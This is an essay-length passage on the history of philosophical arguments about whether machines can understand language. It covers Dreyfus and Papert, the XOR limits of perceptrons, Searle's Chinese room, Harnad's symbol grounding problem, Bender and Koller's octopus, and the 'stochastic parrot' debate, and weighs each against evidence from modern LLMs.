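Neither equation alone gives the value of *x* or *y*, and each unknown depends on the other. But adding the equations gives 2*x* = 200, so *x* is 100 and *y* is 1. A program can likewise keep several possible meanings open and look for a combination that fits. Dreyfus took his own failure to think of a method as a sign that none existed. Papert called this the "unthinkable fallacy".

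Some of Papert's corrections were simple arithmetic. Dreyfus had explained the success of draughts programs by saying that a computer could explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves ahead. With only five possible moves at each turn, there would be 5²⁰ sequences, or about 95 trillion. A computer that checked a million a second would need three years to choose one move, so exhaustive search to that depth could not be what made draughts easier than chess.

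Papert also thought the comparison between people and computers was unfair. A program might play chess badly because it was a computer, or because it knew very little about chess. To find out which, one should compare it with a human beginner, and he wrote that the computer won under those conditions.

He called ambiguity a serious practical problem for programs that listen to speech or read texts, and objected only to Dreyfus's explanation of why. Showing that Dreyfus's reasons were bad did not help anyone build a program with common sense, and symbolic AI made slow progress towards one in the following decades.

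This may be why later assessments of Dreyfus are much kinder than Papert's. Armstrong and colleagues judged his work "very prescient". He had correctly expected the optimism of 1965 to fade, and had identified ambiguity and context as serious obstacles when most experts had not. They think he could have improved AI research if he had been less hostile to the people doing it. In their view, his mistake was to go too far by treating the limits of the programs of the day as limits of digital machines in general. They also point out that it was hard to know at the time whom to trust. The experts who planned the 1956 Dartmouth conference on AI turned out to be less reliable than a philosopher from outside the field, although by every reasonable measure they should have been more reliable.

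Dreyfus thought that real progress would need machines of another kind, which he called "non-digital automata". He quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had asked whether engineers could design a computer that worked naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". That is a fair description of a neural network, but neither of them seems to have expected that an ordinary digital computer could run one.

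### The light on the stairs

Papert also saw little promise in neural networks. In his 1968 paper, he made fun of "romantic" researchers who expected intelligence to emerge from machines that were randomly connected, self-organising or merely unintelligible. The next year he and Marvin Minsky published *Perceptrons*, a book in which they proved limits on what some simple networks could do.

A light on a staircase with a switch at each end gives the best-known example. The light is on when exactly one switch is up, and off when both are up or both are down. Logicians call this function "exclusive or", or XOR. Write 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for one that is down. A perceptron with a single layer multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and turns the light on if the total exceeds a threshold θ. To get all four cases right, its weights would have to satisfy

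$$0\le\theta,\qquad w_1>\theta,\qquad w_2>\theta,\qquad w_1+w_2\le\theta$$

The leftmost condition keeps the light off when both switches are down. The two in the middle turn it on when one switch is up, and the last keeps it off when both are up. Adding the middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ is greater than θ. This contradicts the last condition, so no weights will work, however long anyone trains the perceptron.

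One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. Let *h* be 1 if both switches are up and 0 otherwise, which a unit can compute by checking whether *x*₁ + *x*₂ is greater than 1.5. The output unit then turns the light on if

$$x_1+x_2-2h>0.5$$

With one switch up, the left side is 1 and the light goes on. With both up, it is 2 − 2 = 0, and the light stays off.

Minsky and Papert proved more general results of this kind. For example, a perceptron can tell whether a picture contains an odd number of black dots only if at least one of its detectors is connected to every point in the picture. They knew that networks with more layers could do more, but nobody then had a good way to train such networks. They suspected that extending the work to many layers would be sterile, but presented this as a guess that others should check.

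Many readers nevertheless took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general. The proofs don't support that verdict, because a limit on one unit, or on one layer of units, need not limit a network with many layers. Substituting a human for the machine shows this. A single nerve cell, if it worked like one of these units, could not compute XOR either, but a person on the stairs has billions of nerve cells in many connected layers and can easily say whether the light should be on.

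In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a method for training networks with several layers. They replaced the sharp threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output. An algorithm can then work backwards from an error and calculate how much each weight contributed to it. They tried the method on XOR, among other problems. Minsky and Papert's theorems are still true of the perceptrons they described, and LLMs are trained with a descendant of the 1986 method.

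### Ambiguity and table tennis today

LLMs now easily explain that the toy box was in a playpen. But this famous example appears in many of the texts they learned from, so new sentences of the same type are better evidence. Researchers made a test from a pair of sentences by Terry Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" refers to the councilmen. If "feared" becomes "advocated", "they" refers to the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a reader needs to know something about councils and protests to tell who "they" are. By 2019 a language model could answer about 90% of such questions correctly, and newer models do better.

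Translation has improved in the same way. In 1962 Bar-Hillel ruled out fully automatic translation of near-human quality, even for scientific texts. LLMs now achieve that quality between widely used languages, though they are less reliable in languages with little text to learn from. Their developers did not give them a universal encyclopedia or rules for choosing between playpens and writing pens.

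These models have no bodies, so a system can resolve ambiguity in a text without one. A follower of Dreyfus could fairly answer that the people who wrote the training texts had bodies and had put boxes into playpens. That would make bodies necessary for producing the texts but not for reading the story. Someone could also deny that the model knows what a box is, but whether its words are grounded is a separate question from whether it chooses the right meaning.

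Machines have been slower to acquire physical skills. In a 1967 article, Dreyfus discussed an MIT robot that took minutes to pick up a block and doubted that such a machine could ever calculate fast enough to play table tennis. Papert replied that the delay came from a slow electronic eye, which the researchers had chosen because it made their programs easier to change. He said that the same robot had already caught a ball, and that he had started the table tennis story himself as a joke.

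In 2024 a robot arm from Google DeepMind played 29 matches of table tennis against people and won 13. It beat every beginner and lost to every advanced player. Digital computers controlled it, running neural networks trained partly in simulation. Tidying a room has proved harder than returning a serve, because every room is different and there is no general rule for where things belong. At the start of 2026, most experts still agreed that robots could not do general housework.

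## The Chinese room and the symbol grounding problem

Dreyfus and Bar-Hillel expected programs to fail at tasks that people find easy. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, instead imagined a program that answered questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker, and argued that a computer running it would still not understand Chinese.

Searle had in mind the programs of Roger Schank at Yale, which answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but when asked, people answer that he didn't. Schank's programs could answer such questions too, because they had a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers said the programs literally understood the stories.

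Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The people outside call one batch a story and another questions, but he doesn't know this. The rules tell him which characters to hand back, and they identify characters only by their shapes. After some practice, nobody outside can tell his answers from a Chinese speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories just as well. He understands the English stories but not a word of the Chinese ones, even though he is running the program for Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it understands nothing either.

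His 1984 chapter *Can Computers Think?* sets out the premises:

1. Programs are purely syntactic, which means that they specify what to do with symbols by their shapes.
2. Minds have semantics, or meanings. A wish for a cold beer is about beer.
3. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics.
4. So no program is sufficient by itself to give a system a mind.

Searle accepted that machines can think, because he held that brains are machines and that they think. He wrote that an artificial brain made of nerve cells presumably would too, and he called it "an empirical question" whether Martians could think with brains made of something else. He denied only that anything could understand just because it runs the right program.

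### No limit on behaviour

Searle's target was "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. He had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. He put no limit on what a computer could do. *Can Computers Think?* predicts that computers will get much better at simulating human behaviour, and adds that the argument does not depend on the state of technology. Searle wrote that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to believe that it had a mind, until we learned that it was running a program.

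This makes Searle's conclusion an inner claim, so how well an LLM writes Chinese is not evidence for or against it. People who cite the Chinese room sometimes forget that bad performance doesn't support his conclusion. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it* (Bishop, 2020) explains AI errors, such as self-driving car crashes, by saying that computers "cannot understand anything at all". But the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese and still makes no mistakes that a Chinese speaker wouldn't make, so a lack of understanding doesn't explain why another system answers badly.

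### Neurons and the systems reply

Searle tested strong AI by putting himself in the computer's place. We can test his own argument on someone who does understand Chinese, such as a woman in Beijing reading the hamburger story. Her neurons respond to electrical and chemical signals, and none of them knows what a hamburger is. Churchland and Churchland (1990) made the same point in *Could a machine think?*: "no neuron in my brain understands English, although my whole brain does."

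Many people take the Chinese room to show the following:

1. Nothing that carries out the steps of the program understands Chinese.
2. A system cannot understand Chinese if nothing that carries out its steps does.
3. So the system does not understand Chinese.

The second line is false of the woman in Beijing, so this version rules out humans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the philosopher David Cole imagined that each of his neurons was conscious. The neurons would wrongly find it implausible that together they produced someone who understood English.

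Whether Searle needs the second line depends on what the man in the room stands for. Defenders of the systems reply hold that he is only a component, like a computer's processor, and that the whole system of man, rule book and notes understands Chinese. Searle found it hard to believe that adding bits of paper to a man who doesn't understand Chinese could produce something that does. His better answer was to suppose that the man memorises the rules and does all the work in his head, even outdoors. The man is then the whole system, and he still doesn't know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" means.

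In the memorised version, Searle no longer infers something about the whole from one of its parts, so the woman's neurons are not a counterexample. But he does infer that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him does. The philosopher Jack Copeland objected that parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, although most of us could not solve them ourselves. Cole imagined asking the room, in Chinese, questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not describe Searle's height or breakfast. If running the program creates someone who understands Chinese, that person isn't Searle, and we can't conclude anything about that person from Searle's ignorance of Chinese.

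Searle rightly complained that his critics' only reason to believe in a second mind was that the answers were right, when the dispute was about whether right answers are enough. The systems reply shows that his example doesn't prove that the system lacks understanding, but it gives no evidence that the system has any. Searle also argued that, by the same reasoning, his stomach would understand things, because an observer can describe digestion as information processing. But a stomach cannot answer questions about whether the man in the story ate his hamburger, and an observer who read an answer into its contents would be making it up.

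*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) criticises both sides for arguing about who understands without defining understanding, which lets Searle dismiss anything as not real understanding. It also points out that someone outside the room could ask it any arithmetic question. No finite list of answers covers every sum, so the rule book must contain a general method. The room therefore differs from Blockhead, which only looks up stored replies. Searle would say that a general method is still only syntax.

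*Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) argues that Searle conceded too much to computers. The man in the room understands his instructions, knows that Chinese is a language and would like to learn it, while a computer does none of these things. This difference strengthens the case against the computer's processor understanding anything, but it also makes the man a poor substitute for the processor, which in this respect is more like a single nerve cell.

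### Simulated brains and other minds

In another reply, a program simulates the firing of every nerve cell in the woman's brain as she reads the story. If the computer running the program doesn't understand Chinese, it is hard to see why she does.

Searle answered with a thought experiment about water pipes. A man follows a rule book to open and close valves in a huge set of pipes, which has one connection for each synapse (a junction between nerve cells) in a Chinese speaker's brain. The system produces answers in Chinese. Searle thought it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understood Chinese. In his view, the pipes copy the pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to cause understanding, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

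A simulated storm is not a storm, but a simulation of someone adding 2 and 2 produces 4, and Searle himself credited his desk adding machine with "calculating capacities". The storm example doesn't show whether understanding is more like a storm or like addition.

Searle's position looks stranger when a brain is replaced gradually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient called Otto whose nerve cells fail one at a time. Surgeons replace each with an artificial cell that sends the same signals, so the rest of his brain works as before and he goes on talking normally. Pylyshyn wrote that on Searle's view such a patient would "eventually stop meaning anything" by what he said. Otto would never mention the change, and nobody could say which cell made the difference. Searle could accept this consequence without contradicting himself, but it gives others a reason to doubt his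 view.

The other-minds reply extends Turing's answer to Jefferson from feelings to understanding: if we judge people by their behaviour, we should judge computers the same way. Searle answered that he was asking what understanding is, not how we detect it in others, which is a fair distinction.

However, Searle also said that we should stop crediting a robot with a mind if we can account for its behaviour without assuming one, especially if we know that it runs a program. By that standard, if neuroscientists traced every word the woman in Beijing says to signals between her nerve cells, they would have shown that she never understood Chinese. Searle would reply that her nerve cells cause her to understand, whereas a program does not cause a computer to understand. His argument therefore depends on a difference between what brains and programs can cause.

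### The luminous room

Churchland and Churchland thought that Searle had no right to assume that syntax is insufficient for semantics, since this premise is nearly the same as his conclusion. The Chinese room is supposed to support it, so they invented a parallel case from physics. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. An opponent might have argued as follows:

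1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces are not sufficient for luminance.
4. So electricity and magnetism are not sufficient for light.

The opponent supports the third line by imagining a man in a dark room waving a magnet up and down. By Maxwell's theory this makes electromagnetic waves, but the room stays pitch black. Maxwell could have answered, correctly, that the man is producing waves of the same kind as light, but is moving the magnet too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵, for anyone to see them.

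The luminous room shows that an example can make a false premise look obvious, but not that Searle's premise is false. Maxwell had an advantage over defenders of strong AI because he could calculate the speed of electromagnetic waves from electrical measurements, and it matched the measured speed of light. Nobody has a theory of understanding that makes such a precise prediction.

Searle also discussed networks modelled on the brain, imagining a gymnasium full of people who each play the part of a nerve cell. Churchland and Churchland replied that a fair simulation, with one person for each cell and a child running along each connection, would need at least 10¹⁴ people, the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. They saw no reason to be sure that such a large system could not think. They agreed with Searle that symbolic AI had poor prospects, but their reason was that symbolic programs did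 badly at tasks that brains do quickly.

### The causal powers of brains

Searle held that anything with a mind must have causal powers equal to those of a brain, and that no program supplies them. In *Searle's Chinese Box*, Hauser (1997) found two meanings in this requirement. "Equal causal powers" may mean only the power to produce a mind. The requirement is then trivially true, but saying that computers lack this power assumes what Searle set out to prove. The phrase may instead mean all the powers of a brain. Computers do lack some of those, but nobody has shown that a mind needs all of them. Hauser compared the argument under this second reading to arguing that dynamite cannot kill anyone because atomic bombs can and dynamite is less powerful.

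Plenty of evidence shows that brains cause understanding, since injuries to particular areas can destroy it. Brains also differ from computer chips, in their chemistry for example, but there is no evidence that understanding depends on any of these differences. Searle compared the mind to photosynthesis and to the production of milk, which no computer simulation can replace. Chemists can test whether a liquid is milk, but Searle offered no such test for understanding, and he rejected the usual one of asking questions.

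Searle therefore exempts humans from his argument by assuming they differ from machines, and he makes no claim about performance. He may still be right that they differ. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes researchers as "deeply divided" over whether LLMs understand what they read and write.

### Three predictions

Although Searle predicted no failures, Armstrong and colleagues extracted three predictions from his paper and the intuitions behind it:

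- Philosophical progress on the gap between syntax and semantics may help people design better AI.
- Researchers in symbolic AI wrongly credit simple programs with understanding, and their approach will not succeed.
- Other things being equal, a project that builds AI from brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies what the mind does in an ordinary computer program.

In 2014 they judged the first two correct because the field had moved away from symbolic AI, but thought it too early to judge the third.

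The second prediction is the most impressive. Winograd's program SHRDLU had symbols labelled "red", "block" and "pick up", which made it easy to believe that the program knew what a red block was. But Searle's reasoning applies to every program, so it gave him no reason to expect symbolic programs to do worse than neural networks. Armstrong and colleagues say only that the decline of symbolic AI supports his intuition that its designers were missing something. The evidence for the first prediction is weaker, because better training methods and faster computers did more than philosophy to replace symbolic AI.

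The third prediction has done badly since 2014 if "components" means hardware, because LLMs are programs running on ordinary digital chips. To derive the prediction, Armstrong and colleagues also had to assume that understanding is harder to simulate for a system that lacks it. Searle never said this, and the success of LLMs doesn't refute his actual claims.

Because performance cannot provide evidence about Searle's conclusion, the most useful evidence would be a well-tested theory of how brains produce understanding. Such a theory might identify a property of nerve cells that chips lack or a pattern of activity that chips can share. A model's statements about its own understanding are weak evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2024 ChatGPT responded that it understood English words and then, when asked about Searle, that it "doesn't truly understand meaning in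 the human sense". Either answer could have come from its training texts, which contain both opinions.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Stevan Harnad edited the journal to which Searle submitted the Chinese room argument, and he discusses its early reception in the interview *Steven Harnad*. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad turned Searle's worry into a problem engineers could work on.

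Suppose you have to learn Chinese using only a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every word you look up leads only to more Chinese words. This is very hard but perhaps not impossible, since scholars have deciphered ancient languages using what they already knew of another language and of the world. Harnad thought it would be impossible to learn Chinese this way as a first language, and that symbolic AI had set its programs the same task. The symbols in such a program, like the words in a book, would have meaning only for the people who read them.

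In the three-line form:

1. A purely symbolic program connects its symbols only to other symbols.
2. Nothing can know what its symbols mean if it connects them only to other symbols.
3. So a purely symbolic program does not know what its symbols mean.

An ordinary person is no counterexample to the second line, because people also connect words to things that they see, hear and handle. This difference is real and easy to check. A child who learns the word "horse" has usually seen a horse or a picture of one, and Schank's programs had no eyes or hands. Meaning also plainly depends on it in some cases, since nobody can pick out a horse in a field without some information from the field. Harnad's argument therefore spares humans by an evidenced difference, at least for words like "horse". (Blind people's knowledge of colour shows that a word's usual sense is not always necessary, and whether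 a large body of text can teach more than a dictionary is a separate question.)

Harnad's argument also leaves room for machines that have such connections, and he sketched one. It would keep copies of what its sensors receive, which let it judge how alike two horses look. From these it would learn the features that distinguish horses from other things, and he suggested a neural network for this step. The name "horse" would then be attached to a detector for horses. With another detector for stripes, the machine could learn a new word from a description:

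$$\text{zebra} = \text{horse} + \text{stripes}$$

A machine or person that had never seen a zebra could recognise one from the description "a horse with stripes". The word "zebra" would inherit its grounding from "horse" and "stripes".

#### Words for things nobody has seen

Harnad required only that some words link directly to the senses and that other words inherit their grounding from those. Requiring every word to have its own link would rule out humans, because people understand words like "mortgage", "Tuesday" and "minus one", which don't name anything visible.

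People may not learn abstract words in this way. "Zebra" has a neat definition, but philosophers have failed for more than two thousand years to agree on one for "justice", and children still complain that a punishment is unjust. They seem to learn the word from many examples and from the way other people talk about them. Whatever the explanation, a machine that has grounded its basic words can use descriptions and conversation to learn the rest, as people do. Someone who says that it cannot understand "justice" because it has never seen any must explain how people, who have not seen any either, understand the word.

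#### Cameras and robots

Many LLMs now accept pictures as well as text. In a common design, one network turns a picture into lists of numbers, which the language model processes together with the words. Training on pictures and their captions adjusts the weights so that a picture of a horse makes the word "horse" more likely. Neural networks had a similar role in Harnad's plan.

*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) looked inside models to see how such a connection forms. The researchers built a small artificial setting, because large models are too complicated to interpret directly, and then found similar trends with a set of conversations about pictures. They concluded that grounding can arise from a model's training. Evidence from inside a model is better than a good caption, since a model can sometimes guess a caption from the words alone.

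*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that pictures don't solve the problem, because they reach the language model only as more encoded data. Searle made the same argument about robots, imagining himself inside a robot's head, receiving Chinese symbols that, unknown to him, came from its camera. But no light reaches the parts of the brain that recognise a hamburger either. As Churchland and Churchland point out, the eye sends the brain almost a million separate signals, and the brain has only these to work with. If encoding were enough to prevent grounding, it would prevent it in people too.

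The same paper has a better objection, taken from a 2024 study by Jones, Bergen and Trott. Models trained on pictures responded to some of the visual features that people respond to, but differed from people over the orientation of objects and what one can do with them. These are differences in performance, so they could disappear in a later model. The paper also makes the stronger claim that even robots will lack grounding as long as they only represent the world and don't experience it, which no test of a robot's behaviour could disprove.

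A robot that hears "cup" and reaches for one gets feedback that pictures don't provide. It finds out whether it has picked up the cup or knocked it over, and it can correct the next attempt. Harnad's own standard was behavioural. He asked whether a system can tell apart, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to, and he listed handling objects among the human abilities a theory has to explain. Models with cameras can already identify and describe most everyday objects in photographs, but robots handle them much less reliably, so machines are partly grounded by this standard.

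Researchers can also test for grounding directly. They could remove every picture of a zebra from a model's training data, tell the model that a zebra looks like a horse with stripes, and ask it to pick out the zebra from photographs of unfamiliar animals. Repeated failure would count against the claim that the model had connected the words "horse" and "stripes" to what horses and stripes look like.

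Harnad conceded in 1990 that passing such tests would not guarantee that a machine's words meant anything to it, though he thought passing them was as close as we could hope to get. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 2012 that a robot with grounded symbols could still lack the feeling of understanding. A robot that recognised a zebra would not refute this later claim, which is about the robot's experience.

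## Stochastic parrots and the claim that text alone cannot give understanding

Harnad thought nobody could learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese dictionary. An LLM has much more to learn from, including novels and manuals, but in 2020 two linguists argued that no amount of text would give it understanding. A year later, one of them helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrot". Many people now use the phrase to argue something different, that an LLM can't understand anything because it just predicts the next token.

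The 2020 argument is about what a system learns from, and the popular one is about what it does when it runs. A system could learn from video and still produce one token at a time, so an answer to one argument may not answer the other.

### The octopus

Emily Bender told Quanta Magazine (2025) that she and Alexander Koller wrote their paper to put an end to a long series of arguments on Twitter about whether language models understand. It didn't. In the paper, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is a relation *M* between expressions *E* and the communicative intents *I* that people use them to convey:

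$$M\subseteq E\times I$$

Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. Someone who hears "It's cold in here" and closes the window has understood in this sense. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, because its training data contain the expressions but not the intents.

In their example, two English speakers, A and B, are alone on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and eventually predicts B's replies well. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself. Small talk goes smoothly. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did, and A suspects nothing. Then a bear attacks. A grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus, which has never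 seen a bear or a stick, can't help. Bender and Koller say that the octopus would fail the Turing test at this point if A survived the attack.

In Searle's Chinese room, the man's answers never reveal that he doesn't understand Chinese, but the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment is eventually found out. Bender and Koller write that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". They are therefore making a claim about performance, which we can check, as well as one about understanding.

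Bender and Koller also considered whether enough text might let the octopus keep up the pretence forever. They replied that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many messages and replies. But as with Bar-Hillel's infinitely many facts, people have finite memories too, so B must answer new messages in some other way. Bender and Koller would say B does it by understanding. That may be true, but a pocket calculator answers new sums without memorising or understanding them. They would still need to show that an octopus with a gift for statistics could not learn general methods too.

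### The prompts, then and later

Bender and Koller tried the bear example on GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI. Its advice included "Take one stick and punch the bear", followed by a run to the store. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals". Four of its five attempts gave seven, six, ten and five, and the other gave no answer. They wrote that this problem was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM", where a pure LM is a model trained only to predict text.

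OpenAI announced GPT-3 the same year. It was also a pure LM, but more than 100 times as large. In OpenAI's tests, it got every two-digit addition right and about 80% of three-digit additions. OpenAI searched the training text for the three-digit problems and found only 17 of 2,000 additions and 2 of 2,000 subtractions. The search could have missed sums written in other forms, such as in a sentence about calories, but GPT-3's mistakes also looked like failed calculations, such as forgetting to carry a 1. These results showed within months that the prediction about pure LMs and simple arithmetic was wrong.

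Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, had also expected GPT-3 to fail. He told Quanta Magazine that he gave it logic questions to show his group it had only memorised things, but after several tries he had to admit it was "definitely much more than a party trick".

LLMs now handle the bear example easily. They usually tell A to stop running, because the bear is faster, and to make herself look big. This is weaker evidence than GPT-3's sums, because the example is now famous and so is probably in the training texts. Current models also learn from pictures, people's rankings of answers and automatic checks, and Bender and Koller allowed that data of this kind could teach a system some meaning.

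The octopus is a misleading guide to LLMs partly because it has read so little. It knows two people's small talk, while GPT-3 had learned from hundreds of billions of tokens, much of it written to explain things to readers who had never seen them. Bender and Koller held that the amount of text makes no difference to their argument. It does make a difference to the bear. An emergency operator who has never seen a bear can tell a caller what to do because she has read about it. (She has seen sticks, of course, and GPT-3 had not.)

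#### Programs and photographs

Two other thought experiments are stricter. In the first, a model reads all the well-formed Java programs on GitHub, without seeing any of them run, and then has to say what a program will output. Colleagues objected that code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state the correct output for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed that a model could learn from these, but only if its developers first equipped it to recognise them, which would give it more than form to learn from. LLMs can work out what many short programs do, although their developers did not build in a special way to recognise unit tests. Ordinary text has its own equivalent of unit tests, such as a recipe's description of how the dough should look after an hour.

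In the second thought experiment, a model gets large collections of English text and photographs, but nothing that connects them. Then someone shows it a picture and asks how many dogs are jumping. Models that take images as input can answer such questions, but they learned from captioned pictures, so they don't refute Bender and Koller.

A 2025 study by Dominik Schnaus, Nikita Araslanov and Daniel Cremers comes closer. A network trained on text places "cat" nearer to "dog" than to "lorry", and a network trained on images does the same with photographs of cats, dogs and lorries. The researchers looked for the pairing π of words with groups of photographs that makes the two sets of distances agree best. In simplified form, it minimises

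$$\sum_{i,j}\big(d_{\text{text}}(i,j)-d_{\text{image}}(\pi(i),\pi(j))\big)^2$$

For many small sets of categories, this method correctly paired words with pictures without any examples of correct pairs. The researchers had looked for sets that were likely to work, and pairing ten words with ten groups of pictures is a much simpler task than counting jumping dogs. Still, the pattern of a language's words contains some information about what the words refer to, which a system can use once it has pictures, whereas Bender and Koller had assumed it would contain none.

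### Learning words in a shared world

Nobody learns a first language from text alone, so no human is a counterexample to the premise that nothing can learn meaning only from form. Bender and Koller support this with evidence about children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. Toddlers learned the name of an object from an adult who was looking at it with them, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. Children learn words by noticing what other people are attending to and guessing what they want to say.

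A machine may not have to learn this way. One study that Bender and Koller cite found that babies from English-speaking families learned to tell Mandarin speech sounds apart when a person spoke Mandarin in the room, but not when they heard it on television or radio. Speech sounds are form, so the study suggests that babies need company even to learn form. Language models learn a good deal of grammar, which is also form, from text alone, as Bender and Koller accept. We can therefore infer little about what a network needs from what babies need.

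Whether a system needs information from outside the text depends on the ability. There is good evidence that it does for picking out a dog in a photograph, but GPT-3 showed that it doesn't for simple arithmetic. Bender and Koller assume that it does for understanding in general. Their definition of understanding doesn't settle the matter, because a model that reads A's message and works out that she would like to survive seems to have recovered her intent. They could reply that the intent concerns a real bear, to which the model has no connection, but then understanding requires more than recovering the intent.

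Researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers can handle human language, were almost evenly divided on this. Quanta Magazine reports that when they surveyed their own field in 2022, 51% of 480 respondents agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Colour without sight

People blind from birth use colour words without ever having seen a colour. They are the closest human parallel to a text-trained model, at least for these words.

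In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared what blind and sighted adults knew about how animals look. They tested 20 blind adults and two groups of sighted adults, one of 20 people and one of 35. The participants ranked animals by size and height and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour, among other tasks. The blind and sighted groups agreed substantially on everything except colour.

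This was surprising because sighted people found colour easiest to put into words. If blind people had learned how animals look by remembering descriptions such as "elephants are grey", they should have done best on colour. The researchers concluded that blind people mostly worked out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. For example, blind people judged that a bat has the texture of a mammal and the shape of a bird.

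In 2021 Bedny's group asked blind and sighted people why objects have the colours they do, as well as what those colours are. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But both groups thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to match in colour than two cars, and they explained why in similar ways. They also made similar guesses about the colours of objects the researchers had invented. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke had expected the opposite, that a blind person might learn facts about colours but could not understand them.

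These studies show that people can learn to reason about colour without seeing it, though not that blind people know what yellow looks like. They also don't show that text alone is enough, because blind people have four other senses and a lifetime of conversation. *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* (Lin, 2024) makes this objection. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, wrote that pink made her think of a baby's cheek, and an LLM has never touched one. Lin is right about this difference. But Lin also says that LLMs cannot truly replicate mathematical reasoning without lived experience, which is hard to maintain as a claim about performance after the proofs of 2026.

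LLMs' lack of senses affects how they rate words. In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues compared how people and LLMs rated about 4,400 words, for instance on how pleasant a thing is, how much one sees or smells it, and which parts of the body one uses with it. The models' ratings were closest to people's on qualities that had little to do with the senses or the body, less close on the senses, and least close on movement. Models also trained on pictures were closer to people on visual ratings. This supports a moderate version of Bender and Koller's view, that text teaches some parts of a word's meaning much better than others.

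### What the parrot paper said

The phrase "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means involving chance) comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). Most of the paper is about possible harms, including that large models might repeat the prejudices in their training texts and that readers might trust fluent output too much. One example is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after software translated his Facebook post, "good morning", as "attack them".

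"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" introduces the parrot while explaining why people find meaning in a model's output. Readers automatically imagine a writer who wants to tell them something, and the paper argues that there is no such writer. It describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely they are to occur together, but "without any reference to meaning". It also argues that learning from such training data never involves telling anyone one's thoughts, so the model's text can't rest on an intention to communicate, a model of the world or an idea of what the reader is thinking.

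The 2021 paper cites and relies on the octopus argument, and adds a claim about what is inside the network. The popular version drops the part about training data and says that an LLM is *just* a parrot, or *just* autocomplete. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, point out that these two claims are different. Something that predicts words might still use them with meaning, and real parrots copy sounds rather than predict words.

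In 2022 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". This is human substitution, but it works only against the popular version of the argument. Bender, Gebru and colleagues exempted people because people learn to speak by sharing thoughts with listeners. Altman gave no reason to think this difference is unimportant.

### "It just predicts the next token"

The popular argument runs:

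1. An LLM just predicts the next token.
2. Nothing that just predicts the next token can understand.
3. So an LLM cannot understand.

People don't normally predict tokens, so how to substitute a human into the argument depends on what "just" means in the claim that the machine just predicts tokens. It may mean that a complete description of the machine's small steps includes only prediction. The same kind of description of the woman in Beijing would include only signals between nerve cells, so on this reading the argument also rules out humans. Or "just" may mean that the machine does nothing else that deserves a name, such as reasoning or planning. On this reading the argument doesn't rule out the woman, but its first premise assumes the conclusion.

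Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference from a low-level description the redescription fallacy. They compare it to saying that a piano can't produce harmony because it is only hammers hitting strings. The description is accurate and complete, but hammers hitting strings can produce harmony.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a related complaint in a 2024 talk about what is special about humans. He objected to what he called just-a-ism, whose followers say that an LLM is just a next-token predictor or function approximator but never ask whether they themselves are just bundles of neurons and synapses. He still suggested a difference between people and programs that can be discussed, whether or not it matters: anyone can copy a program, rewind it and run it again, while each person exists only once.

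The fallacy doesn't make every low-level description irrelevant. Blockhead's stored replies count against its intelligence because we know what a list of replies can't do. Millière and Buckner treat stored replies as the explanation to rule out first, since networks can memorise a lot of their training data and a memorised answer doesn't show understanding. But "it predicts the next token" describes only the output and the training task, and leaves open whether the network looks up an answer or works it out.

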